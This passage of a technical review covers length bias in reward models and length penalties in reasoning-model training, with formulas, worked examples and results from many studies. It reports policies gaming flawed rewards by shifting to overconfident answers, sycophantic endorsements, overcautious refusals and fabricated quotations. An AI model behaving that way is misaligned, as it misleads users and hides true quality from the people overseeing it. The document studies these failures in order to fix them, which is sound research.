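The reason accuracy fell is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging, which the reward model already scores lower, so optimization moves the policy toward confident answers whether or not they are right. They did not test whether the reward depended more on stated confidence in the trained policies' responses, which would be the most direct evidence. They also did not count refusals. A policy that declined to answer more often would lose accuracy too, though they consider this explanation unlikely. The penalty may also have obscured some of the reward model's signal about quality, but that alone would not push accuracy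 below its level before training.

A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU would have concluded that shortening the answers had no downside.

Sycophancy did not change significantly. When the user questioned a correct answer, the policy abandoned it 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% with the weaker penalty and 60% with the stronger one. Other kinds of sycophancy may be more closely tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage such endorsements, but the training experiment didn't measure them. The association with length was also not reliable when the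 models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault.

Miao and colleagues (2025), a different research group, had earlier tried the linear penalty of Singhal and colleagues on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues attributed the remaining problem to overcautious refusals. That would be a shift to a feature other than confidence. But Miao and colleagues described the refusals only qualitatively and did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies refused.

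### Correlations across prompts and within them

A correction can also miss the length bias that matters for optimization if it relies on the pooled correlation between length and score, which mixes responses to all prompts. Best-of-N and GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt, so they depend on the within-prompt correlation.

Lamparth and colleagues measured both while testing post-hoc calibration, which subtracts the score expected for an answer's length. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses, and five reward models each picked one response with the correction and one without it. On AlpacaEval's instructions, calibration reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, which suggests that it worked almost completely.

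The table shows the within-prompt correlations before and after calibration, the length-controlled win rate of the responses chosen after calibration against those chosen before, and the change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Correlation, mathematics | Accuracy change, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | −0.5 points |
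| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | −3.6 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 0.0 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | −0.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | +0.4 points |

Calibration weakened DeBERTa's strong length bias on both sets of prompts. After calibration, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones in mathematics, probably because the pooled curve also reflects differences between prompts. The mathematics results fit the earlier example of an easy and a hard question, in which subtracting the pooled trend rewarded length. On AlpacaEval, instructions that tend to get long answers may also get high-scoring ones. The pooled curve would then rise too steeply for the answers to any single instruction, and subtracting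 it would penalize length too much.

The chosen answers were mostly about as good as before, except that the AllenAI model lost 3.6 points in mathematics. The within-prompt correlation did not predict the results well either. Skywork's smallest model acquired the strongest bias toward short answers but had the best win rate. Null-space projection, which removes a length direction from the reward model's internal state, brought the AllenAI model's correlation on AlpacaEval to −0.011, but the model's win rate was 46.2%, lower than with calibration.

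With the other four reward models, projection had win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. It may have done better than calibration because it estimates the length direction from long and short responses to the same prompt. However, some of the researchers who ran this comparison had helped develop projection, and the team left calibration at its default strength. The team also did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen responses. The results show that length bias can remain or reverse even when the pooled correlation is low, but not that the bias moved to another feature.

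### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by comparing the best policy under the corrected reward with the best policy under the original reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than length changed on average. A feature is spurious if average true quality in the audit data does not depend on it when the prompt and the other features are held fixed.

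| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effective change | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They classify the stronger penalty in their training experiment as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and treating stated confidence as the other spurious feature. The same method can also produce different outcomes when developers estimate the correction from different audit data, such as human judgments instead of AI judgments.

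Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong or because it removes useful information that length carried. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) found signs of the second problem. Balancing the data by length and separating the reward into two heads both weakened the correlation with length, but each also more than doubled the error rate on prompts where the annotators had favoured the longer response.

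The names of the outcomes suggest causal links that the definitions don't require. Any change in another spurious feature counts, even an improvement. If the original reward made a policy both wordy and sycophantic, and a length correction reduced both faults and raised quality, the result would count as contaminated success. Harmful substitution requires only that another feature changed and quality fell, not that the first change caused the second.

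### Two theorems about checking a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit data alone can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the data.

The proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit data. In each, the learned reward is the sum of three features, labelled here length, formatting and quality. True quality is the third feature alone, and the correction removes length. The features are unrelated in the audit data. The cases differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in the reference model's responses. The table gives the results in standard deviations for β = 1.

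| Correlation of length with formatting | Correlation of length with quality | Change in formatting | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, reward model and correction are the same in every row, so every accuracy, correlation or win rate computed from them is too. Adding more prompts or features to the audit data would not help, because the missing information is about the policy. In the third row, the policy uses less formatting than it would have without the correction, and quality falls because longer responses were slightly better, so the outcome's name fits only loosely.

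The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It depends on the audit data differing from the reference model's responses. If the audit responses come from the reference model and β is known, an evaluator can weight each response by exp(reward/β) to estimate how the optimized policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable if that policy would mostly write responses that the reference model rarely produces.

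Scores on fixed data still have some predictive value. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues discuss, trained ten reward models with different amounts of label error. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the optimized results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose a reward model, but two reward models with similar accuracy may lead to quite different policies.

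The second theorem shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome from the responses of both optimized policies, the true quality of those responses and a list of the spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by changes in averages that the evaluator can compute from those responses. The theorem is mainly useful for specifying what developers need to measure.

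Both theorems assume that the rewards and features are bounded on the reference model's responses, that no feature duplicates the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The last assumption is only roughly true of real text. The theorems also describe the best possible policies, but training may stop well before reaching them. The classification uses averages, so it would not detect a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount.

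### Checks for a length correction

The most useful check is to optimize against the original and the corrected reward from the same starting policy, and compare the responses. Best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning is enough. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They also recommend running the test on at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can help one policy and harm another. The measure of quality should not rely on the same criteria as the reward, or it may share the reward's errors.

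Developers should compute any correlation with length within prompts, and report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves the spread but keeps the ranking of responses, the policy behaves as if β had doubled. The policy then stays closer to the reference model, and a reader could mistake its shorter answers for evidence that the correction removed a bias.

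If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with, for example, 25%, 50% and 75% of the correction. If any of these strengths improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed useful information, and adjusting its strength will not restore it. The developer can also estimate the correction separately from human and AI judgments to see whether the result depends on the audit data.

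Few published studies include such checks. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish successful mitigation by their definition. For five, there was evidence that quality had fallen in some setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the reviewers' own best-of-N experiment. Another 12 tested the policy and reported better quality, but did not report what happened to a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the policy's quality changed. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses. These figures measure how rarely researchers have looked for substitution, not how often it happens, and all 12 reported improvements could be genuine successes.

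Correcting several features leaves fewer others for the bias to shift to. Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report that their method reduces biases involving length, sycophancy and format, and also improves results after training. But their tests do not cover confidence, and a developer can't list every feature that a reward model might favour. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the Skywork reward model used in the confidence experiment. Lamparth and colleagues report that it favoured 10 of 17 tested attributes that an AI judge disliked, including fabricated quotations and triple spaces between words.

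Deciding which features are spurious also takes judgement. Justified confidence helps readers decide what to trust, so a rise in average confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise to match, because readers are then misled. Comparing confidence with correctness, as the TriviaQA test did, is more informative than counting hedges.

The training experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so its 15-point drop in TriviaQA accuracy doesn't show how much a length penalty usually lowers accuracy. Larger policies may learn to write less without harm. Some other corrections have shortened answers without lowering the win rate, as the fitted bias curve did for Qwen. But a win rate can't rule out the same problem, because a judge may also favour answers that sound more certain than they should.

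## Formulas for length penalties in reasoning training

A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one does not penalize a policy for continuing to write after it has solved the problem. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, writing over 10,000 tokens in reply to "What is 2 + 3?". Trainers add a length term to the reward because the extra tokens keep users waiting and cost operators money.

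In *CODA*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal that such a term tries to approximate. If a policy spends n tokens on question q, the value of doing so is

$$U_q(n) = \Pr(\text{correct}\mid q,n) - \lambda\,C(n)$$

where C(n) is the cost of n tokens and λ is the price of that cost in accuracy. The policy should keep reasoning until another token costs more than it adds to the chance of success. On an easy question it reaches that point quickly. On a hard question it takes longer, even at the same price per token. A trainer can't measure this success curve for every prompt, so actual length rewards rely on cruder signals, such as the lengths of other rollouts or the share of them that are correct.

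### A fixed cost per token

The most direct design subtracts the same amount for every token:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y\text{ correct}\} - \lambda\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

Suppose a policy produces four rollouts for one prompt, with correct answers of 400, 600 and 800 tokens and a wrong answer of 200. With λ = 0.002, the correct answers score 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and the wrong one scores −0.4, which is higher than the longest correct answer. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the advantages are +1.52, +0.17, −1.18 and −0.51, in the same order, so the update discourages the 800-token correct answer more than twice as strongly as the wrong one.

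A shorter wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct one whenever λ times the difference in length exceeds 1. In this group, that happens when λ is above 1/600, or about 0.0017. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large λ can make the policy collapse into short, incorrect outputs, while a small λ may barely shorten the outputs.

Lowering λ to 0.0005 fixes this group, changing the scores to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.1. But on a competition problem, a correct solution of 10,000 tokens would score −4, while a wrong guess of 1,000 tokens would score −0.5. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses the penalty α·len(y)/L_max, where L_max is the maximum length. If α is below 1, no correct answer can score lower than a wrong one. However, the signal is weak on short problems. With α = 0.5 and a maximum of 16,000 tokens, the scores of the 400-token and 800-token answers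 differ by only 0.0125.

### Penalties relative to other responses

A trainer can avoid choosing a single scale by comparing each response with others to the same prompt. O1-Pruner, an early method of this kind, uses responses from a reference model. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives its reward as

$$\frac{L_{\text{ref}}}{\mathrm{len}(y)} - 1 + \lambda\,\big(S(y)-S(y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

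where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ratio rewards extreme brevity heavily. If the reference length is 600 tokens, a 200-token response earns 2 points for its length alone, so a 600-token correct answer outscores a 200-token wrong one only if λ is greater than 2.

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was another early case. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) summarizes its reward as the correctness reward minus a function of length. Arora and Zanette (2025), who developed a similar method at the same time in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, remark that Kimi's version seems to lack an adjustable coefficient for trading accuracy against length. Theirs has one:

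$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y\text{ correct}\}\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for prompt x, so z is how many standard deviations longer a response is than the average correct one. The sigmoid σ keeps the penalty between 0 and α. Wrong answers score 0, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one as long as α is below 1.

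In the four-rollout group, the three correct answers have a mean length of 600 tokens and a standard deviation of about 163, so their z values are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. With α = 0.4, their rewards are about 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69. The wrong answer gets 0, so it gains nothing from being short. The group's mean reward is 0.6, so all three correct answers have a positive advantage, and the shortest has the largest.

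Arora and Zanette tested values of α from 0.05 to 0.4 on two models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. Reinforcement learning without a length penalty (α = 0) also shortened responses, so that run is a better baseline than the original model. Compared with that run, α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 22% fewer on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition. The largest value, 0.4, shortened responses so quickly that accuracy fell more than in the other runs.

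They also prove that the best possible policy under this reward is always correct, provided that every prompt has some correct response and the policy can assign any probabilities to its responses. Such a policy would always write the shortest correct response. Training can still reduce accuracy, because it samples only a few responses per prompt and training on one prompt affects responses to others. Pressure to be brief on easy problems can therefore also cut reasoning that hard problems need. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), which restates this reward, tries values of α up to 1.0. At α = 1.0, the longest correct answer in the example would score only 0.23.

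### How normalization cancels the coefficient

Arora and Zanette depart from standard GRPO in one further respect. They compute a rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts, a method called leave-one-out, and they don't divide by the standard deviation. With a length penalty, this division has a side effect when every rollout is correct. The rewards are then R_i = 1 − αf_i, where f_i is the value of the sigmoid for rollout i. Their mean is 1 − αf̄ and their standard deviation is α·std(f), so the advantage is

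$$A_i=\frac{(1-\alpha f_i)-(1-\alpha\bar f)}{\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(f)}=-\frac{f_i-\bar f}{\mathrm{std}(f)}$$

The coefficient α cancels, so if the group contains only the three correct answers, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 whether α is 0.4 or 0.0004. Trainers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only when the penalty is so small that the spread in rewards is comparable to that constant.

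Arora and Zanette illustrate the size of the effect with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer's advantage is then (α/2)/(α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73. A correct answer has the same advantage when only two of eight rollouts are correct. So when the policy always solves a problem, the update reinforces brevity as strongly as it reinforces a rare success on a hard problem.

A wrong answer in the group changes this, because the gap between correct and wrong rewards then dominates the standard deviation. In the four-rollout group, the advantages of the shortest and longest correct answers differ by 0.62 with α = 0.4 and by 0.05 with α = 0.04. Without the wrong answer, they differ by 2.45 in both cases. As a policy improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, so the pressure to shorten grows even if α stays fixed.

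When Arora and Zanette restored the division by the standard deviation, response length dropped rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. This division makes little difference when the reward depends only on correctness. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares four variants of GRPO that normalize differently, using a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their average accuracies ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two runs of the same variant could differ by almost 2 points. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) offers an explanation. Dividing by the standard deviation does no harm when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but it makes tiny differences between closely spaced rewards count as much as large ones. A length penalty turns the sparse correctness reward into one with many closely spaced values.

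Dr. GRPO, one of the variants in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, solves the problem by leaving out the division. *APR* (2026) instead recommends DAPO, another variant, which excludes groups whose rollouts are all correct. But those groups come from the easiest prompts, where the policy can probably save tokens with the least risk, so excluding them also discards useful training data.

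A milder form of the problem remains even without the division. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group in which 15 of 16 responses are correct. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so correct responses that are longer than average may get negative advantages. With the sigmoid penalty at α = 0.4 and an average sigmoid value of 0.5, this happens to any correct response more than about half a standard deviation longer than average, and the update then makes that response less likely. On an easy prompt this may be what the trainer wants, but it can also discourage careful reasoning that the policy needs elsewhere. The paper therefore chooses α so that the typical high-quality response keeps a positive advantage, and accepts that this fails when all the responses are equally good.

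Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) constrain the sign of each answer's advantage in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*. They raise any negative advantage of a correct answer to the smallest positive advantage in the group, and they cap the advantages of wrong answers at zero. The update then never discourages a correct answer, although it still reinforces shorter ones more. Their full method cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model by 39% and raised its average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 69.3% to 71.1%. Ordinary GRPO reached 71.3% but shortened responses far less. The full method also reduces the reinforcement of text that follows the first correct answer, so its results can't be attributed to the limits on advantages alone.

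### Length penalties on wrong answers

Whether wrong answers should be penalized for length is disputed. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* applies the penalty to them so that a model doesn't waste tokens on problems beyond its ability. This would make sense if the model could identify such problems in advance. The argument against it is that, early in training, long failed attempts may be the closest the policy comes to a solution.

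*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Correct answers received a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity in every run, while the weight β of the length term for wrong answers varied. The table gives accuracy and average response length on MATH-500, where the model started at 88.8% and 5,553 tokens.

| Weight β on wrong answers | After 400 steps | After 800 steps | After 1,200 steps |
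|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs that penalized length only in correct answers. If correct-only runs collapse half the time, three in a row would collapse by chance one time in eight. These runs are therefore weak evidence that β caused the collapse, but much better evidence that a correct-only penalty doesn't prevent it.

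Lee and colleagues' explanation relies on the cancellation described above. When every answer in a group is wrong, the length term alone determines the advantages, and the division gives the penalty full strength however small β is. The division keeps any advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9, although Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as growing without limit when lengths become nearly equal. The pressure is dangerous because it doesn't weaken as the responses converge on the same length.

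Another problem with their account is that it assumes wrong answers lose more reward the longer they are. The reward formula they give for these runs subtracts β(1 − len(y)/L_max), which penalizes a long wrong answer less than a short one. If they trained with that formula, it pushed wrong answers to be longer, and their explanation can't account for the collapses. Alternatively, the printed formula may have a sign error.

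One proposal to prevent both kinds of collapse is a bonus given only to correct answers. The bonus depends on how an answer's length compares with a moving average for recent correct answers, and it shrinks when accuracy drops. The reported result is 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500, with accuracy comparable to the original model's.

Some trainers reward wrong answers for being longer, to encourage more thorough attempts. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AutoThink, which lowers the reward for correct answers as they get longer and raises it for wrong ones. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding length on wrong answers made responses longer without making them more accurate. Penalizing length only on correct answers is the safer default because the policy can't earn more reward by changing the length of a wrong answer.

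### Diluted baselines and mismatched difficulty

Giving wrong answers a flat reward of 0 has a side effect of its own. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) analyse a correct-only linear penalty, where a correct answer earns 1 − γ·len(y). Suppose n of the G rollouts are correct, with an average length of L̄. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct rollout is

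$$A_i=\Big(1-\frac nG\Big)-\gamma\Big(\mathrm{len}(y_i)-\frac nG\,\bar L\Big)$$

The formula compares the answer's length with (n/G)L̄ rather than with L̄, the average length of correct answers. The first value is smaller because the wrong answers contribute no length. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

In the four-rollout group, the correct answers average 600 tokens, but the diluted baseline is 450. With γ = 0.0005, a 600-token answer receives a penalty of 0.075 even though its length is average for a correct answer. If it were the only correct answer, the baseline would be 150 tokens and the penalty 0.225. The penalty is therefore larger on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

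Peng and colleagues conclude that correct answers pay too much for their length. Rearranging the equation shows more precisely what happens:

$$A_i=\Big(1-\frac nG\Big)\big(1-\gamma\bar L\big)-\gamma\big(\mathrm{len}(y_i)-\bar L\big)$$

The second term compares the answer with other correct answers, as intended, so dilution doesn't change the preference among correct answers. It does weaken the reward for being correct, multiplying it by 1 − γL̄, which is 0.7 in the example. On a problem whose correct solutions average 1,800 tokens, the factor would be 0.1, and the policy would learn very little from solving it.

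The other fault they identify is that a penalty with a fixed γ doesn't adjust to the difficulty of the problem. It can overwhelm the correctness signal on hard problems, which need long solutions, yet be too weak to remove redundant text on easy ones.

Their remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes separate advantages for correctness and length and then combines them:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta A_i^{\text{len}},\qquad A_i^{\text{len}}=\frac nG\Big(\sigma(z_i)-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\in\mathcal C,\,j\ne i}\sigma(z_j)\Big)$$

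A^acc is the standard leave-one-out advantage for correctness, and 𝒞 is the set of correct rollouts. The formula compares each correct answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers, so wrong answers don't affect the baseline. Wrong answers get a length advantage of zero. The factor n/G weakens the length signal when few rollouts are correct.

In the four-rollout group, the correctness advantages are +0.33 for each correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. The length advantages of the correct answers are −0.31, 0 and +0.31. Subtracting these with a weight of β = 0.2 gives totals of about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27, so the average-length answer now has no length penalty.

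Peng and colleagues tested DDCA on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model and on DeepScaleR, the same model after further reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy and average length.

| | Distilled, GSM8K | Distilled, AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR, GSM8K | DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 86.9%, 1,700 | 31.1%, 8,301 |
| No length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 87.2%, 1,424 | 30.8%, 7,994 |
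| GRPO with linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 86.9%, 672 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

Across four tests, DDCA shortened the distilled model's responses by 19% compared with training without a penalty, and average accuracy was 68.5% instead of 68.1%. It shortened DeepScaleR's responses by 26%, and average accuracy was 72.2% instead of 72.5%. These are good results, but small differences on AIME deserve little weight because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

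The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest test, where it removed 75% to 87% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. This is the opposite of the prediction that a fixed penalty is too weak on easy problems. The cancellation of the coefficient fits the result better. The linear penalty ran under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so penalizes length most strongly on prompts that the policy always solves. DDCA omits that division, so some of its advantage over the linear penalty may come from this change rather than from the conditional baseline or the difficulty factor.

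### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

Xiang and colleagues also use the share of correct rollouts as a measure of difficulty. Their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) gives each of K rollouts the reward

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf 1\{y\text{ correct}\}-\beta\,\mathrm{len}(y)\,\max\big(p(x),\,1/K\big)$$

where p(x) is the share that are correct. A prompt that the policy always solves carries the full cost per token, and one that it solves a quarter of the time carries a quarter of it. Wrong answers pay too. (In defining the reward, Xiang and colleagues also call the length factor a normalization constant, but a constant would be the same for every rollout and would have no effect on the advantages.)

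The main ALP experiment sets β to 10⁻⁷, so even a response of 16,384 tokens, the longest possible in training, loses at most 0.0016 in reward. Yet ALP cut DeepScaleR's token use by about half with no significant loss of accuracy. A penalty this small could hardly have done so unless normalization magnified it. The experiment used GRPO. If it kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the penalty would change advantages by less than 0.01 in groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts, but would be magnified to full strength in groups where every rollout is correct. Most of ALP's sensitivity to difficulty would then come from normalization, and very little from p(x).

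By the same reasoning, ALP has a weakness on prompts that the policy never solves. The minimum of 1/K keeps a small penalty in place, and the division restores it to full strength. The update would then shorten failed attempts on the hardest prompts, where ALP is supposed to leave room for long reasoning.

Xiang and colleagues found that the trained policy used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times for DeepScaleR before training. A published model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward had a ratio of 4.57 without any explicit adjustment for difficulty. The two trained models had different starting points, and all three ratios come from tests with a 4,096-token limit, which cuts off long responses to hard problems.

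Another option is to treat length itself as the sign of difficulty. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give wrong answers 0 and correct answers

$$R(x,y)=1+\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{len}(y)^{\gamma}}$$

With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, the powered length penalty of Ling and colleagues gives a correct answer a reward of 1.20 at 400 tokens and 1.14 at 800. The difference falls from 0.06 to 0.02 between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Ling and colleagues contrast this with Arora and Zanette's reward, which standardizes lengths within each prompt, so that a spread of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens matters about as much as one of 300 to 600. Under the powered penalty, length differences in the longer range have almost no effect, and the reward depends mainly on correctness. This property is preserved because Ling and colleagues, like Arora and Zanette, use leave-one-out advantages.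 Dividing by the standard deviation would restore the full length signal on any long problem that the policy always solved.

Training with both rewards used only GSM8K, but the 7-billion-parameter distilled model was also tested on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the powered penalty gave 55.7% accuracy with 9,056 tokens, and Arora and Zanette's gave 48.7% with 9,721. Before this training, the model scored 54.7% with 12,816 tokens. On GSM8K, the powered penalty gave 90.1% with 218 tokens and Arora and Zanette's gave 89.2% with 226, both below the original model's 92.6%. The powered penalty therefore preserved accuracy on hard problems but lost some on easy ones, where the penalty was strongest.

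Ling and colleagues also limited responses to 2,000 tokens during training. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) cautions that models trained under a short limit may learn to produce short outputs regardless of the length reward. The comparison between the two rewards is therefore more informative than the total tokens saved.

Wu and colleagues' method, CODA, goes further and rewards length on hard problems. Its reward is

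$$R=\mathbf 1\{y\text{ correct}\}\,\Big(1+\big(\beta\,w^{\text{hard}}-\alpha\,w^{\text{easy}}\big)\,\sigma(z)\Big)$$

z measures length relative to the whole group. The weight w^easy rises from 0 to 1 as the share of correct rollouts rises from 75% to 100%, and w^hard rises from 0 to 1 as that share falls from 25% to 0%. Between 25% and 75%, length has no effect. With α = β = 0.2, longer answers to an always-solved prompt lose up to 0.2 in reward, while longer correct answers to a rarely solved prompt receive extra reward. Wu and colleagues subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so α's effect is not rescaled for each group.

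For a model with 4 billion parameters, CODA reduced the average response to simple word problems from 803 tokens under ordinary GRPO to 104, with no loss of accuracy. Average accuracy over eight tests was 63.2%, against 62.7% for GRPO. On AIME 2024, responses were 8% shorter than under GRPO despite the bonus for length, though the bonus may have protected long reasoning from the easy-side penalty.

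Even with the same penalty per token on every problem, the best length is greater wherever extra tokens keep improving the chance of success, so the ideal that Wu and colleagues start from doesn't require a lower penalty per token on hard problems. The practical reason to scale the penalty by difficulty is that correct answers to hard problems are rare during training, and a penalty can obscure the little information they provide.

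### Multiplicative rewards and delayed penalties

A multiplicative reward makes any credit for brevity conditional on correctness. Arora and Zanette's reward already has this form. In *HMPO*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine it with a length target taken from the policy's own responses. Their target b is the median length of the correct rollouts, and a correct response of n tokens earns

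$$R=\begin{cases}\min\!\big(1,\ \cos\frac{\pi n}{2b}+\lambda\big) & n<b\\[2pt] 0 & n\ge b\end{cases}$$

Wrong answers earn 0. With λ = 0.8, the value used in the experiments, a correct answer shorter than about 87% of the median length gets the full reward. As length increases from there, the reward declines to 0.8 just below the median and then drops to 0. The median falls as responses get shorter, so the target tightens without any adjustment by the trainer.

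Zheng and colleagues describe the design as putting correctness first and length second. The formula gives wrong answers no reward, but it also treats at least half of the correct answers as wrong. The table compares it with other designs on the four rollouts.

| Reward | Correct, 400 tokens | Correct, 600 tokens | Correct, 800 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.002 per token | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
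| Correct-only sigmoid, α = 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Powered penalty, α = 4, γ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0 |
| CODA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HMPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

HMPO discourages the 600-token and 800-token correct answers as much as the wrong one. If only one rollout in a group is correct, its length is the median, so it gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from solving the problem.

The measured loss of accuracy was nevertheless small. Zheng and colleagues applied HMPO to three Qwen3.5 models, with 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters. Averaged over tests of mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following, responses became 46%, 42% and 19% shorter, and accuracy fell by 0.02, 0.68 and 0.10 points. These models are far larger than those in most such studies, but the runs were very short and reached their best balance of accuracy and length after only 16 to 24 training steps. In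 Lee and colleagues' experiments, even the runs that later collapsed looked healthy after 400 steps, so these results can't show whether HMPO stays stable in longer training.

A trainer can also wait until the policy is reliably correct before penalizing length. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this a lazy length penalty in *Shorten After You're Right*. It starts only once training accuracy is improving steadily, and it penalizes only correct responses that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 250 tokens, only the 800-token answer in the example would be penalized, not the 400-token or 600-token answers. The tolerance allows small differences in length, which might reflect useful checking, and the delay lets the policy explore long solutions while it is still learning.

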